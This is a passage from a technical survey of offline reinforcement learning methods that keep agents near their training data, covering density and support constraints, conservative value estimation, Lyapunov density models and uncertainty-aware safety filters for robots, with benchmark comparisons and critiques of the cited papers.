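Supported Policy Optimization (SPOT), from Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses an explicit density estimate. In the ideal version, the Bellman target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ with π_β(a′|s′) > ε

A stricter threshold rejects more of the rarer actions, which can lower the Q-values even if every estimate is accurate. If these rejections lower the target by at most α(ε) when Q is the true optimal function, the resulting Q-values are at most α(ε)/(1 − γ) below the optimum. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.02 per step could grow to 2.

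A policy network can't easily satisfy a threshold in every state, so Wu and colleagues constrained the average log-density instead and turned the constraint into a penalty. The policy minimises

−Q(s, π(s)) − λ log π_β(π(s)|s)

The algorithm approximates the log-density with a VAE's lower bound. Before adding the penalty, it divides Q by the average size of the Q-values in the batch, so that λ has a similar effect on different tasks. Using several VAE samples to tighten the bound did not improve results further. The finished policy runs without the VAE, whereas BCQ needs its generative model for every action.

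Unlike a threshold, this penalty favours higher density everywhere, even among actions that are already common. For a Gaussian behaviour policy with mean m and standard deviation σ, the penalty is, apart from a constant, λ(a − m)²/(2σ²). If Q rises with slope g, the best action under the combined objective lies gσ/λ standard deviations from the mean. With g = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is one standard deviation when σ is 0.1, but three when σ is 0.3. The same λ therefore keeps the policy near common actions when the data are narrow but allows much rarer ones when the data are varied, so an engineer can't translate it into a fixed percentile.

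CPED, the method for which Zhang and colleagues built their normalising flow, defines a safe region:

−log π_β(a|s) < ε

The policy maximises Q within this region, and a multiplier sets how heavily violations count. Zhang and colleagues found a percentile hard to set in high dimensions, so they set ε to the average over the current training batch. If this is the average negative log-density, the region is quite strict, and would exclude about 39% of the recorded actions if they were Gaussian in the hopper's three action dimensions. They also kept the multiplier high early in training, when the critic is least reliable, and lowered it in steps as the policy settled. On most locomotion tasks this schedule gave better returns than a constant multiplier.

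Over five seeds, CPED averaged 88.0 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, against 85.9 for SPOT. On six AntMaze datasets it averaged 62.8, against 59.9 for SPOT and 65.4 for implicit Q-learning (IQL), which uses a sample constraint. The gain over SPOT is small and may not come from the better density model, since CPED also uses a different threshold and schedule. CPED's standard deviations exceeded 10 on the medium-expert data for the hopper and half-cheetah. Zhang and colleagues suggest that expert data need tighter control.

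### Searching near recorded actions

Mao and colleagues' own algorithm, ANQ, uses neighbourhoods whose radius depends on how good the recorded action was:

ε exp(−αA(s,a)), where A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage A is positive for actions that are better than usual in that state. With ε = 0.1 and α = 1, an action with an advantage of 0.5 has a radius of 0.06, and one with an advantage of −0.5 has a radius of 0.16. The search therefore stays close to good actions and goes farther from bad ones, which are more likely to have a better alternative.

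Training has to find the best action in all these neighbourhoods without listing them. One network learns a shift δ for each recorded pair by maximising

Q(s, a + δ) − λ exp(αA(s,a)) ‖δ‖

so in practice the radius is a soft limit, and λ sets its overall size. V(s) then learns from the Q-values of the shifted actions through expectile regression, which penalises V more for being too low than for being too high. With a strong enough asymmetry, V approaches the highest of these Q-values, and the Bellman target for the critic is r + γV(s′). Finally, the policy imitates the shifted actions, with more weight on those that have high advantages.

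Mao and colleagues proved that the neighbourhoods approximate the true support if a state has enough recorded actions. The number required grows like (2/ε)ᵈ for radius ε in d dimensions, so halving the radius for the half-cheetah's six-dimensional actions requires about 64 times as many. A continuous state almost never occurs twice, so no real dataset has enough actions in each individual state. The method must therefore rely on the networks to generalise between similar states.

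The table gives average D4RL scores over five seeds from Mao and colleagues' comparison. CQL (conservative Q-learning) changes the critic instead of the policy, but Mao and colleagues count it as a density constraint because of its effect on the policy.

| Method | Constraint | 15 locomotion datasets | 6 AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | Support | 38.8 | 23.7 |
| BCQ | Support | 64.5 | 23.8 |
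| CQL | Density | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| IQL | Sample | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| SPOT | Support | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| ANQ | Neighbourhood | 79.6 | 73.6 |

How well a method estimates and enforces its constraint seems to matter at least as much as which constraint it uses. BEAR, BCQ and SPOT all aim for the same set of actions, but their average locomotion scores differ by up to 37 points.

A long-standing objection to all these methods is that a tight constraint ties the agent to poor data, while a loose one lets errors through. Mao and colleagues' tests of λ show both effects in ANQ. A very large λ leaves only the recorded actions, and λ = 0 removes the constraint. As they lowered λ from a large value, the learned Q-values rose, diverging in some runs, and the scores improved before falling. In datasets that mixed expert and random behaviour, ANQ generally beat CQL, IQL and SPOT, and its lead grew as the share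 of expert data shrank. An adaptive radius also did better there than a fixed one. The objection therefore holds for any single setting applied to all the data. Varying the constraint between data points can reduce the conflict but not remove it, because someone still has to choose λ, and the best value depends on errors that can't be identified from the dataset.

### Lowering the values of unseen actions

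*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced CQL, which adds a penalty to the critic's usual training loss:

½ E[(Q(s,a) − y)²] + α (E_μ[Q(s,a)] − E_β[Q(s,a)])

The first term trains Q towards the Bellman target y. In the penalty, E_μ averages Q over actions drawn from a chosen distribution μ, and E_β averages Q over recorded actions. Training lowers the first average and raises the second. If μ favours actions with high estimates, the penalty mostly lowers those estimates. Estimates for recorded actions fall less because, as Levine and colleagues explain, the Bellman term keeps them near y.

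CQL needs no separate density model, but a density ratio appears if we solve for Q. Suppose Q is a table with an independent entry for every action. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s,a) = y − α [μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1]

An action that is rare in the data but common under μ therefore loses the most. For example, the behaviour policy takes an action worth 0.4 on 90% of occasions and one worth 0.9 on the other 10%, and μ chooses each half the time. The two ratios are 0.56 and 5. After one update:

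- At α = 0.1, the common action gets 0.44 and the rare one 0.50.
- At α = 0.2, the common action gets 0.49 and the rare one 0.10.

Doubling the penalty reverses the order, so the agent prefers the worse action even though the targets were accurate. With a suitable α, CQL guarantees that the policy's average estimated value is a lower bound on its true value, but the estimates for single actions can still be too high. In this example, the common action gets 0.44 although it is worth 0.4.

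Subtracting an amount from every Bellman target has the same effect as subtracting it from the reward, so the loss accumulates over the steps that follow. In the example with α = 0.1, a policy that chooses both actions equally often loses 0.18 per step on average. If every later state were the same, its value would fall by 18 at γ = 0.99. GORMPO's density penalty, which Tumay and colleagues subtract from simulated rewards, accumulates in the same way. A penalty on the policy, as in SPOT, has no such direct effect on the values of earlier states. A penalty moved from the policy to the reward will therefore probably need a much smaller coefficient.

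The scores fit this account of the trade-off. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed random and expert data for the walker and half-cheetah and found that CQL did worse as the random share rose. Good actions are rare in such data, so CQL penalizes them heavily. But a larger random share also leaves fewer expert examples, which would hurt any method, so the trend alone doesn't prove that the penalty is responsible.

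### Lowering the values of nearby states

CQL applies its penalty only at recorded states, which leaves the critic unchecked in unfamiliar ones. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalise V there directly. Their method, CSVE, minimises

½ E[(V(s) − y)²] + α (E_d[V(s′)] − E_D[V(s)])

where E_D averages over recorded states and E_d over states around the data. To find the surrounding states, the algorithm starts from a recorded state, takes the current policy's action and asks a learned dynamics model for the next state. The aim is to surround the dataset with a band of low values. Training adjusts α automatically, raising it whenever the average V in this band exceeds the average in the data by more than a chosen budget τ.

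The band is only one step wide, so a disturbance can push the agent past it into states where CSVE has applied no penalty. Chen and colleagues proved that, for a large enough α, the average value over the penalised states is a lower bound on their true average. But the proof requires those states to have non-zero probability under the data distribution, so it covers rare states but not entirely new ones. The penalty also applies to good states, so if the policy has found a better route than those in the data, the states along that route lose value too.

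Over ten seeds, CSVE averaged 74.8 on the 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 67.4 for CQL and 76.7 for PBRL, which uses a large ensemble of networks. It averaged 53.8 on twelve Adroit datasets, where CQL scored 40.3 and IQL 47.6. The clearest gain was on human demonstrations of pen twirling, where CSVE scored 106.2 and IQL 71.5. On human demonstrations of the other three hand tasks, every method compared scored below 10.

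AWAC is the closest comparison, because it is CSVE without the penalty and without an extra term that encourages the policy to explore predicted next states. It averaged 65.8 on the locomotion datasets, 9 points below CSVE, but more than half of that gap comes from a single dataset, the half-cheetah expert data, where AWAC scored 20.0. Raising the weight of the exploration term usually improved CSVE's final score, but high weights could make performance collapse on the hopper and walker. Even with lowered values outside the data, a policy pushed strongly enough to explore there will still reach states with wrong value estimates.

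### Limiting how often the policy visits unseen pairs

The limit in Conservative Density Estimation (CDE) has a more direct meaning. Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation*, work with the share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

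These shares add up to 1. CDE looks for the policy whose shares give the highest average reward, minus a penalty for differing from the data, subject to

d^π(s,a) ≤ ε μ(s,a) for every unseen pair

where μ is a probability distribution over unseen pairs. Since μ also adds up to 1, the policy can spend at most a share ε of its time on unseen pairs altogether. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is equivalent to one undiscounted step at the start of an episode. An engineer can interpret such a number without knowing the scale of the rewards or densities, which is not true of λ in SPOT or α in CQL.

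To apply the limit, CDE generates unseen state-action pairs by taking recorded states and drawing random actions that are at least a set distance from every action recorded there. The limit then caps the advantage an unseen action can have. CDE learns its values by solving a convex optimisation problem instead of repeatedly bootstrapping, and trains the policy only after the values have converged. The guarantee holds exactly only for the ideal solution. With neural networks, the limit loosens by an amount that depends on the fitting error and on how densely CDE samples the unseen actions. Like CQL, CDE does not sample unseen states.

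Cen and colleagues tested CDE over five seeds on tasks with sparse rewards, where errors in bootstrapped values do the most harm. On three datasets for moving a ball through a maze, CDE scored 134.1, 146.1 and 210.0, while CQL scored below 13 on all three. The strongest competitor, OptiDICE, scored 111.0, 145.2 and 155.7. It also works with shares of time but doesn't limit unseen pairs. Results elsewhere were more even. Some versions of the locomotion tasks reward only the best quarter of recorded runs. On these, CDE succeeded in 85.5% of hopper episodes after training on medium data, against 74.0% for CQL, but CQL led on the half-cheetah by 97.6% to 82.0%.

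When trained on only 1% to 30% of the recorded runs, CDE had the highest maze scores at every size, while OptiDICE's scores fell sharply. This is good evidence that the limit on unseen pairs helps, because the two methods are otherwise similar and OptiDICE had been competitive when trained on all the data.

The largest maze also showed the effects of excessive caution. Cen and colleagues mapped where the agent spent its time under several limits. Under a very strict limit, the agent got stuck near its starting positions and at points along the way. This failure would not show up as overestimated values or an unstable loss, so an engineer who monitors only those signals could tighten the limit until the agent stops moving without noticing a problem.

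### Returning from unfamiliar states

All the methods so far try to keep the agent within the data, but a disturbance such as a gust of wind can still push it outside. State Deviation Correction (SDC), an early remedy, adds noise to recorded states and trains the policy to move from these noisy states to the kind of next state that appears in the data. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that automatically returning to the data can be too cautious, because it ignores the reward that the agent could earn in the unfamiliar state.

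SCAS, the method that Mao and colleagues proposed in their work on unfamiliar states, gives more weight to returning to good states, since a dataset may contain many bad ones. For a recorded step from s to s′, it adds Gaussian noise to s to get ŝ. A learned dynamics model M then predicts where the policy's action would lead from ŝ. The policy maximises

(1 − λ) Q(s, π(s)) − λ exp(α[V(s′) − V(s)]) ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²

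The last factor is the squared distance between the predicted next state and the recorded one. The printed formula omits the minus sign needed to make the policy reduce this distance. At α = 5, a recorded step that raises V by 0.1 gets a weight of 1.65, and one that lowers it by 0.1 gets 0.61. SCAS has no explicit density model, because the recorded next states indicate where the data lie.

The correction also discourages unseen actions, even in familiar states, because the easiest way to reach the recorded next state is usually to take an action similar to the recorded ones. On two hopper datasets, the Q-values under SCAS stayed close to the policy's actual returns. SDC diverged without the additional CQL penalty that its designers included.

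With one set of hyperparameters and five seeds, SCAS averaged 67.5 on twelve locomotion datasets, against 59.9 for IQL and 59.1 for CQL. On AntMaze it averaged 68.5, against 65.4 for IQL. To test recovery, Mao and colleagues added noise of magnitude 0.5 to the agent's actions for up to 40 steps in an episode, a strong disturbance given that actions range from −1 to 1. On three hopper datasets and one walker dataset, SCAS scored higher than SDC, CQL and TD3+BC at every level of disturbance, and its scores fell less. The test doesn't show how far outside the data the noise took the agent, so part of the advantage may come from better behaviour in states still fairly close to the data.

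Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP) does use an explicit density. Jiang, Jiang and Tan, in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reward the policy for actions whose predicted next state is likely under the data. In simplified form, the policy maximises

Q(s, π(s)) + α min(log p(ŝ′), τ)

where ŝ′ is the predicted next state after acting from a noisy state ŝ. The agent can return to any familiar region, not just to one recorded state. The cap τ means that it gains nothing by moving from a familiar state to an even more common one, which avoids the constant pull towards high density in SPOT's penalty. A single variational model predicts the next state and estimates its density.

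Over four seeds, DASP averaged 89.0 on the 15 locomotion datasets and 68.6 on AntMaze. In the same comparison, SCAS averaged 76.3 and 68.5. Part of the locomotion difference may come from tuning, because Jiang and colleagues chose α separately for each robot. The walker's medium score varied with α, from 108.6 at 0.05 to 100.0 at 0.1 and 85.6 at 100. Scores copied between papers add more uncertainty. For SPOT on random half-cheetah data, this comparison lists 35.3, but the table in the ANQ paper lists 25.4.

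In the recovery test, simulated external forces pushed robots trained on medium data into unfamiliar states. The table shows the scores under the largest force, with the drop from the undisturbed score in brackets. OSR-10 is an earlier method that learns which action leads from one state to another and uses this to guide the policy back to familiar states.

| Robot | SDC | OSR-10 | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|
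| Half-cheetah | 34.0 (28%) | 50.8 (24%) | 54.6 (22%) |
| Hopper | 75.5 (17%) | 94.7 (10%) | 89.5 (18%) |
| Walker | 65.3 (19%) | 88.6 (13%) | 89.1 (18%) |

The DASP percentages here are calculated from its published scores with and without the force. Jiang and colleagues report smaller falls of 20.5%, 15.8% and 14.4%, which don't match their undisturbed scores. By the recalculated figures, DASP lost more than OSR-10 on two of the three robots. DASP scored well under force mainly because it started from higher scores, so the test is better evidence that it produces a good policy than that it recovers better than other methods. The test did not include SCAS. Both SCAS and DASP check only the next state, but recovering from a hard push can take many steps.

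### The KL penalty in language models

Language-model training uses a density constraint for the same purpose. Engineers often fine-tune a model to give answers that a learned reward model scores highly. The reward model can be badly wrong about text unlike its training data, and fine-tuning exploits those errors. Engineers therefore commonly subtract β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from the reward for an answer y to a prompt x, where π is the model being trained and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. The average of the logarithm over π's answers is the KL divergence between the two models. The reference model supplies exact probabilities, so there is no density model to fit. At β = 0.1, an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely loses 0.69. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that limiting a chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that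 the trained and reference policies visit reduced the exploitation of faulty rewards more than the usual KL penalty did in four realistic settings, one of them language-model training. The constraint can also be too tight. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, removed the KL penalty when training a model to reason about mathematics, because the model had to move far from its starting point. They could do without the penalty because a fixed rule checked the final answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

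## Keeping the agent near the data over many steps

The constraints described so far check whether an action is familiar or, at most, whether the next state will be. A familiar action can still lead to a state where every available action is unfamiliar. For example, a car may be travelling at a normal speed on a well-known road but already be too close to a wall to stop.

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) therefore constrains the agent by the lowest density it will have to pass through later, instead of by the density of its current state and action.

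### A familiar route to an unfamiliar place

One of their examples puts an agent on a number line. It starts at 0, each action is a whole number added to its position, and the reward equals the action, so moving right pays. The agent plans two steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again, a method called model-predictive control. The planner has exact models of the dynamics and of the data distribution. With this horizon and 100 random actions at the right-hand end, the dataset is:

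| Position | Recorded actions | Probability of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| −1 | −1 | 1/6 |
| 0 | −1 and +1 | 1/6 |
| 1 | +1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, … 99 | 1/600 |

Suppose every planned pair must have a probability of at least 1/6. Moving right twice and moving left twice both satisfy this rule, but the first earns 2 and the second earns −2, so the agent moves right. At position 1, the only recorded action leads to position 2, where no action has a probability above 1/600.

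The records at position 2 are spread over 100 different actions, but together they make up a sixth of the data, as much as those at position −2. A density model of states alone would therefore not flag position 2 as rare.

Planning three steps ahead would avoid the trap here, but Kang and colleagues proved that for any fixed horizon, there is a dataset with a corridor long enough to make the planner fail. Such planners often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead to limit computation and model error.

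### The worst density still to come

In control theory, a control Lyapunov function assigns each state an energy that a suitable choice of actions can always keep from rising. The states below a given energy then form a control-invariant set, which means that an agent starting inside it can stay inside for ever. A Lyapunov density model G(s,a) applies the same idea to the negative logarithm of the density. It has to meet two conditions:

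- For every pair (s,a), the next state s′ has some action a′ with G(s′,a′) ≤ G(s,a).
- For every pair, G(s,a) ≥ −log P(s,a).

The guarantee follows by induction. Choose a density floor c, and let the safe set contain every pair with G ≤ −log c. If the current pair is in the set, then by the first condition some next action does not increase G, so taking it keeps the next pair in the set. By the second condition, −log P ≤ G ≤ −log c for every pair in the set, so the density never falls below c.

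Some useless functions also meet both conditions. A constant above the highest −log P does, but its safe set contains either everything or nothing. The least restrictive valid choice, provided it is continuous, is

G(s₀,a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t,a_t)

This is the worst −log P along the best available route. In the example, moving left has G = ln 6 = 1.79, and moving right has G = ln 600 = 6.40. A floor of 1/6 sets the limit at 1.79, so the agent has to go left. It reaches −2 and stays there with action 0, and every pair on the way has a probability of 1/6. (The policy printed in the paper moves left whenever s < H, where H is the planning horizon. That would carry the agent past −2, so the condition should be s > −H.)

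The agent gives up reward by doing this, since moving right really does pay more.

To compute G, start with E(s,a) = −log P(s,a) and repeatedly apply the backup

G(s,a) ← max{E(s,a), γ min G(s′,a′)}

where the minimum runs over the next actions a′. With γ = 1, the warning about position 2 moves back one position per backup:

| Position and action | Start | After one backup | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
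| 0, left | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 0, right | 1.79 | 1.79 | 6.40 |
| 1, right | 1.79 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| 2, stay | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6.40 |

A discount factor below 1 weakens distant warnings. At γ = 0.9, a value of 6.40 that lies 13 steps ahead is discounted to 1.63. This is less than the current pair's value of 1.79, so the distant value has no effect on G.

### Errors in a learned G

For continuous tasks, Kang and colleagues fitted a normalising flow to get E and then trained G with an actor-critic method. The critic learns G from the backup, and the policy learns to choose the action with the lowest G.

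G is therefore another value function learned from a fixed dataset, and it has the same weakness in reverse, because the policy favors unseen actions where G is wrongly low. To limit this, the algorithm uses the higher of two G networks in each target. It also adds the penalty from conservative Q-learning with its sign reversed, which is meant to raise G at unseen actions. As printed, the penalty pushes hardest on actions whose G is already high. An exact reversal of the original would push hardest on the lowest values, which are the ones that can mislead the policy, so this term is worth checking when reimplementing the method.

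Kang and colleagues also bounded the average error in G that results from imperfect training. The bound is proportional to the error left by each round of fitting, to 1/(1 − γ), and to a factor for how much the density can change along a trajectory. The paper defines this factor by how far the density can rise, although the proof requires a limit on how far it can fall. When the bound is converted into a guaranteed density, the fitting error matters more if the density floor is low, and any error in the density model adds further error.

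The guarantee also weakens over time when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99, a floor of 1/6 falls to about 1/130 after 100 steps, even with no fitting error. Setting γ to 1 removes this decay, but the bound then holds only if G and E become nearly equal after a limited number of steps.

Like GORMPO's bound, the simplest version assumes the density model is accurate even where there are no data. A weaker version allows large errors in a small fraction of the space, but nobody can measure that fraction from the dataset either.

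### Tests on a hopper, a lander and an insulin controller

In the experiments, G constrained a planner that used a learned dynamics model. A simulated hopper had to reach a target position, a lunar lander had to touch down on a pad, and a controller in the diabetes simulator SimGlucose had to keep a patient's blood sugar near a target. The datasets for these tasks had about 8.5 million, 1.65 million and 1 million transitions, respectively.

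At each step, the planner sampled 1,024 random actions, or 8,000 for the lander. It discarded those that violated the constraint and took the one with the best predicted reward from the rest. If none satisfied the constraint, it used a backup policy trained to do so. Using five random seeds, Kang and colleagues compared G with no constraint, a density constraint, and a limit on the disagreement among five dynamics models. G gave the best results on all three tasks, and the planner with no constraint rarely succeeded.

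The experimenters set each threshold as a percentile of the constraint's values on the dataset. In their illustration, the hopper fell over at the 0th percentile, hopped to its goal at the 50th and stood still at the 100th. As with CDE, an overly strict limit stopped the agent from moving, which can't be seen from a low failure rate alone. The successful threshold excluded half of the recorded pairs, far more than a 1% false-alarm rule would.

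Two choices probably favoured G over the density constraint:

- The planner looked only one step ahead, where a density constraint is weakest. The experiments did not test a density constraint over 10 or 20 steps.
- When training G for the hopper and the lander, the experimenters marked the points where episodes ended early as having low density. This gave G information about failures, and the failure rate was also their measure of leaving the data. The density constraint used the flow's own output and apparently lacked this information.

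The results support looking ahead but don't show how much of the gain came from it. The reported scores also use the best threshold for each method, which the experimenters found by running the policies. G also led in the totals over all thresholds, which are more relevant to someone who can't tune the threshold this way.

### Random transitions

The proof assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, use a version of the backup that averages G over the possible next states. But the average can be low even when one possible outcome is bad. Suppose an action leads to a state with G = 1 nine times out of ten and to one with G = 6.4 otherwise. The average is 1.54, so a limit of 1.79 allows the action despite a 10% chance of reaching a state where data are sparse.

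Their method, SAS, applies the idea to an already trained agent. A transformer generates several possible trajectories from the starting state, and the algorithm selects segments that meet a Lyapunov condition and adds them to the transformer's input as examples to follow, without changing any weights. On simulated robot tasks, SAS reduced safety costs and failures by up to a factor of two while maintaining or improving returns. But the densities come from trajectories that the model generates, so an inaccurate model could make a bad route look well supported.

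### Safety filters in a learned world model

A robot that relies on cameras doesn't have a short list of joint angles and positions to fit a density to. One solution is a world model, which compresses each observation into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how actions will change that state. A safety filter can use these predictions to check each action a task policy proposes and replace it with a backup action when necessary.

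The filter needs a margin ℓ(z) that is negative when latent state z is a failure, such as a toppled block. It learns this margin from labelled examples. Reachability analysis then computes the worst margin on the best available route:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

where the maximum runs over actions. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure. This is the backup for G with the signs reversed. If ℓ were log P − log c, V would equal −log c − G. In practice, the filter learns V by reinforcement learning on imagined trajectories, with a discount factor.

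An error in the world model can make a dangerous action look safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, illustrate this with a simulated car. When the car's planned path led into an obstacle absent from the model's training data, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere. The final latent state resembled the training data, so a density check on that state would not have flagged it.

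Their filter, UNISafe, therefore measures uncertainty about the transition. It trains an ensemble of five to ten networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement, u, after subtracting the randomness that each network predicts on its own. The new margin is

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if u exceeds ε, so the reachability analysis treats unfamiliar transitions as failures to avoid in advance.

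### Calibrating the uncertainty threshold

UNISafe sets ε by conformal calibration on recorded trajectories that it did not use for training. For a task with stacked blocks, Seo and colleagues used 100 trajectories:

1. For each trajectory, find the level that u stays below on 95% of steps.
2. Sort the 100 levels and use the 96th smallest as ε.

A new trajectory from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so its level has at least a 96/101 (about 95%) chance of being no higher than ε. The method ranks whole trajectories because steps within a trajectory depend on one another.

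This limits only false alarms, as a percentile threshold on a density does, and only on trajectories from the same source as the calibration data. When a filter intervenes, it changes the trajectories, so the guarantee may not hold for the robot it controls.

Seo and colleagues tested the thresholds on the simulated car, using data from outside the unsafe region. A filter based on the density of the latent state classified 44% of unsafe states as safe. Using the density of the latent state and action together reduced this to 12%, and ensemble disagreement reduced it to 5%. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 reduced the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states from 94% to 71%.

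In the block task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions. LatentSafe is an earlier filter that avoids known failures but ignores uncertainty.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe with a density model | 66% | 24% | 10% |
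| UNISafe with the variance of the ensemble's predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe with ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Ensemble disagreement gave the most successes, although the variance gave slightly fewer failures by stopping the arm much more often. In Jenga tests with a real robot arm, the experimenters replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and in 8% with UNISafe.

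UNISafe can also fail to find a safe way out, so Seo and colleagues added a rule that stops the robot if even the backup action leads to a transition with u above ε.

### Ensembles that agree on a wrong prediction

Like RAVL's critics, these networks can make similar predictions that are all wrong. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) used four simulated control tasks to study the type of world model that UNISafe uses. Imagined trajectories that started from unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards familiar latent states. Disagreement between the networks then fell, even as their predictions moved further from the true outcomes. When the familiar states had high rewards, the predicted returns could also be too high.

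This is less damaging for reachability analysis than for a method that averages uncertainty over a trajectory. V is the worst margin along the trajectory, so it is enough for the uncertainty to clearly cross the threshold at the step where the trajectory leaves the data. The filter fails if the trajectory drifts away from the data without crossing the threshold at any step.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, produced another failure by adding a slippery zone to a simulated car task. The car moved 1.5 times as fast there as in the training data, and UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. This test violates UNISafe's assumption that no unknown disturbance occurs, but an engineer can't rule out such disturbances after deployment.

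Their alternative compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. The size of past errors sets a radius q, and the filter uses the lowest V that it can find within q of the next prediction. Larger errors therefore make the filter more cautious. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the target error rate, αₜ, after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded q and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ gives a larger radius. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The changes balance when one step in five is a miss. This rule doesn't require new data to resemble old data, but the filter also caps q, and the guarantee for the capped radius does require new trajectories to resemble the calibration set.

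Cao and Bansal ran 480 trials with a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When camera images reached the world model ten steps late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe, a competing filter, also prevented many failures. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any method, but it often stalled because it kept treating states as unfamiliar.

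The new filter can react only after an error appears, which may be too late to prevent a sudden failure. Its guarantee limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius, but it doesn't limit how often the robot fails.

### Safe actions that a filter has to refuse

If the dataset contains labelled unsafe actions, conformal calibration can directly limit the share of hazards missed. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, collected one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes in a simulated maze. To accept at most 2% of hazards, they set the threshold at the 11th lowest danger score and refused every action with that score or higher.

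The 2% limit holds for any classifier, but a poor one will refuse many safe actions to meet it. The world model's latent state can make these refusals unavoidable. In the maze, a ball had to avoid a block that was visible only in the camera images. The world model, which had learned to predict its own next latent state, kept almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes in which moving the block changed whether an action was safe. A filter using this latent state gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

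They compared it with a design that added safety labels to the world model's training and another that trained a separate encoder on the labels alone. All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall.

| Source of the filter's latent state | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
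| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner also reached 72% of goals with no filter, but it hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. With the separate encoder, the collision rates fell to 6% and 1%.

The first two filters met the 2% limit on average but missed a much larger share of the hazards caused by the block. An engineer should therefore measure the miss rate separately for each important type of hazard. The calibration also used random actions, whereas a planner selects its actions, so the 2% limit may not hold for the actions the filter checks in use.

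## Value networks whose output has a built-in ceiling

Density models and safety filters act from outside the critic. An engineer can instead change the formula the critic uses to turn its internal features into a value, which needs no second model and adds little computing time. But most such formulas contain no information about where the data lie, so they prevent only some errors.

### The form 1 − ‖φ(s)‖

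Chang and colleagues used a value network that computes 1 − ‖φ(s)‖ to open the microwave. Its output cannot exceed 1, and it approaches 1 only where every feature in φ(s) is near zero.

Suppose φ has 64 features, and in an unfamiliar state they are unrelated to one another, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The squared length averages 64 × 0.2² = 2.56, so the length is about 1.6 and the value is about −0.6. The length varies little with this many features, so the chance of a value above 0 is a few in a million. True values are never negative in a task with a single reward of 1, so such a state would rank below everything in the data.

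The weak point of this calculation is the assumed standard deviation of 0.2 for features outside the data. A recorded state with a value of 0 has a feature vector of length 1, or typically 0.125 per feature, so the calculation assumes that features get larger outside the data. If their standard deviation were 0.05 instead, the length would be 0.4 and the value 0.6, about the same as for a state 50 steps from the goal at γ = 0.99. Training doesn't prevent unfamiliar states from having features near zero, because the loss covers only recorded states.

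Research on extrapolation gives this design mixed support. ReLU features extrapolate linearly, so unless all of them are flat, the length of the feature vector eventually grows with distance and the value falls without limit. This is an advantage over a linear output, which rises in some directions. But the value can peak outside the data before it falls. Suppose the value is 1 minus the length of a single feature, which goes from 0.8 at x = 0 to 0.4 at x = 1, the edge of the data. If the feature continues at the same rate, it reaches 0 at x = 2 and −1.2 at x = 5. The value therefore rises from 0.6 at the edge of the data to 1 at x = 2, then falls to −0.2 at x = 5.

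With 64 features, all of them would have to reach zero in the same place. Training makes this more likely because it shrinks the features together as states get closer to the goal. A state that resembles the goal in one obvious way, such as an open door with the arm jammed behind it, could also get small features.

Kang and colleagues found that signals in image and text networks shrink for unfamiliar inputs, which is the opposite of what this form needs. If the last layers have constant terms, the value would probably be near the average in the data. Without constant terms, φ would approach zero and the value would approach 1, the highest possible. Nobody has shown which behaviour dominates in a value network of this form.

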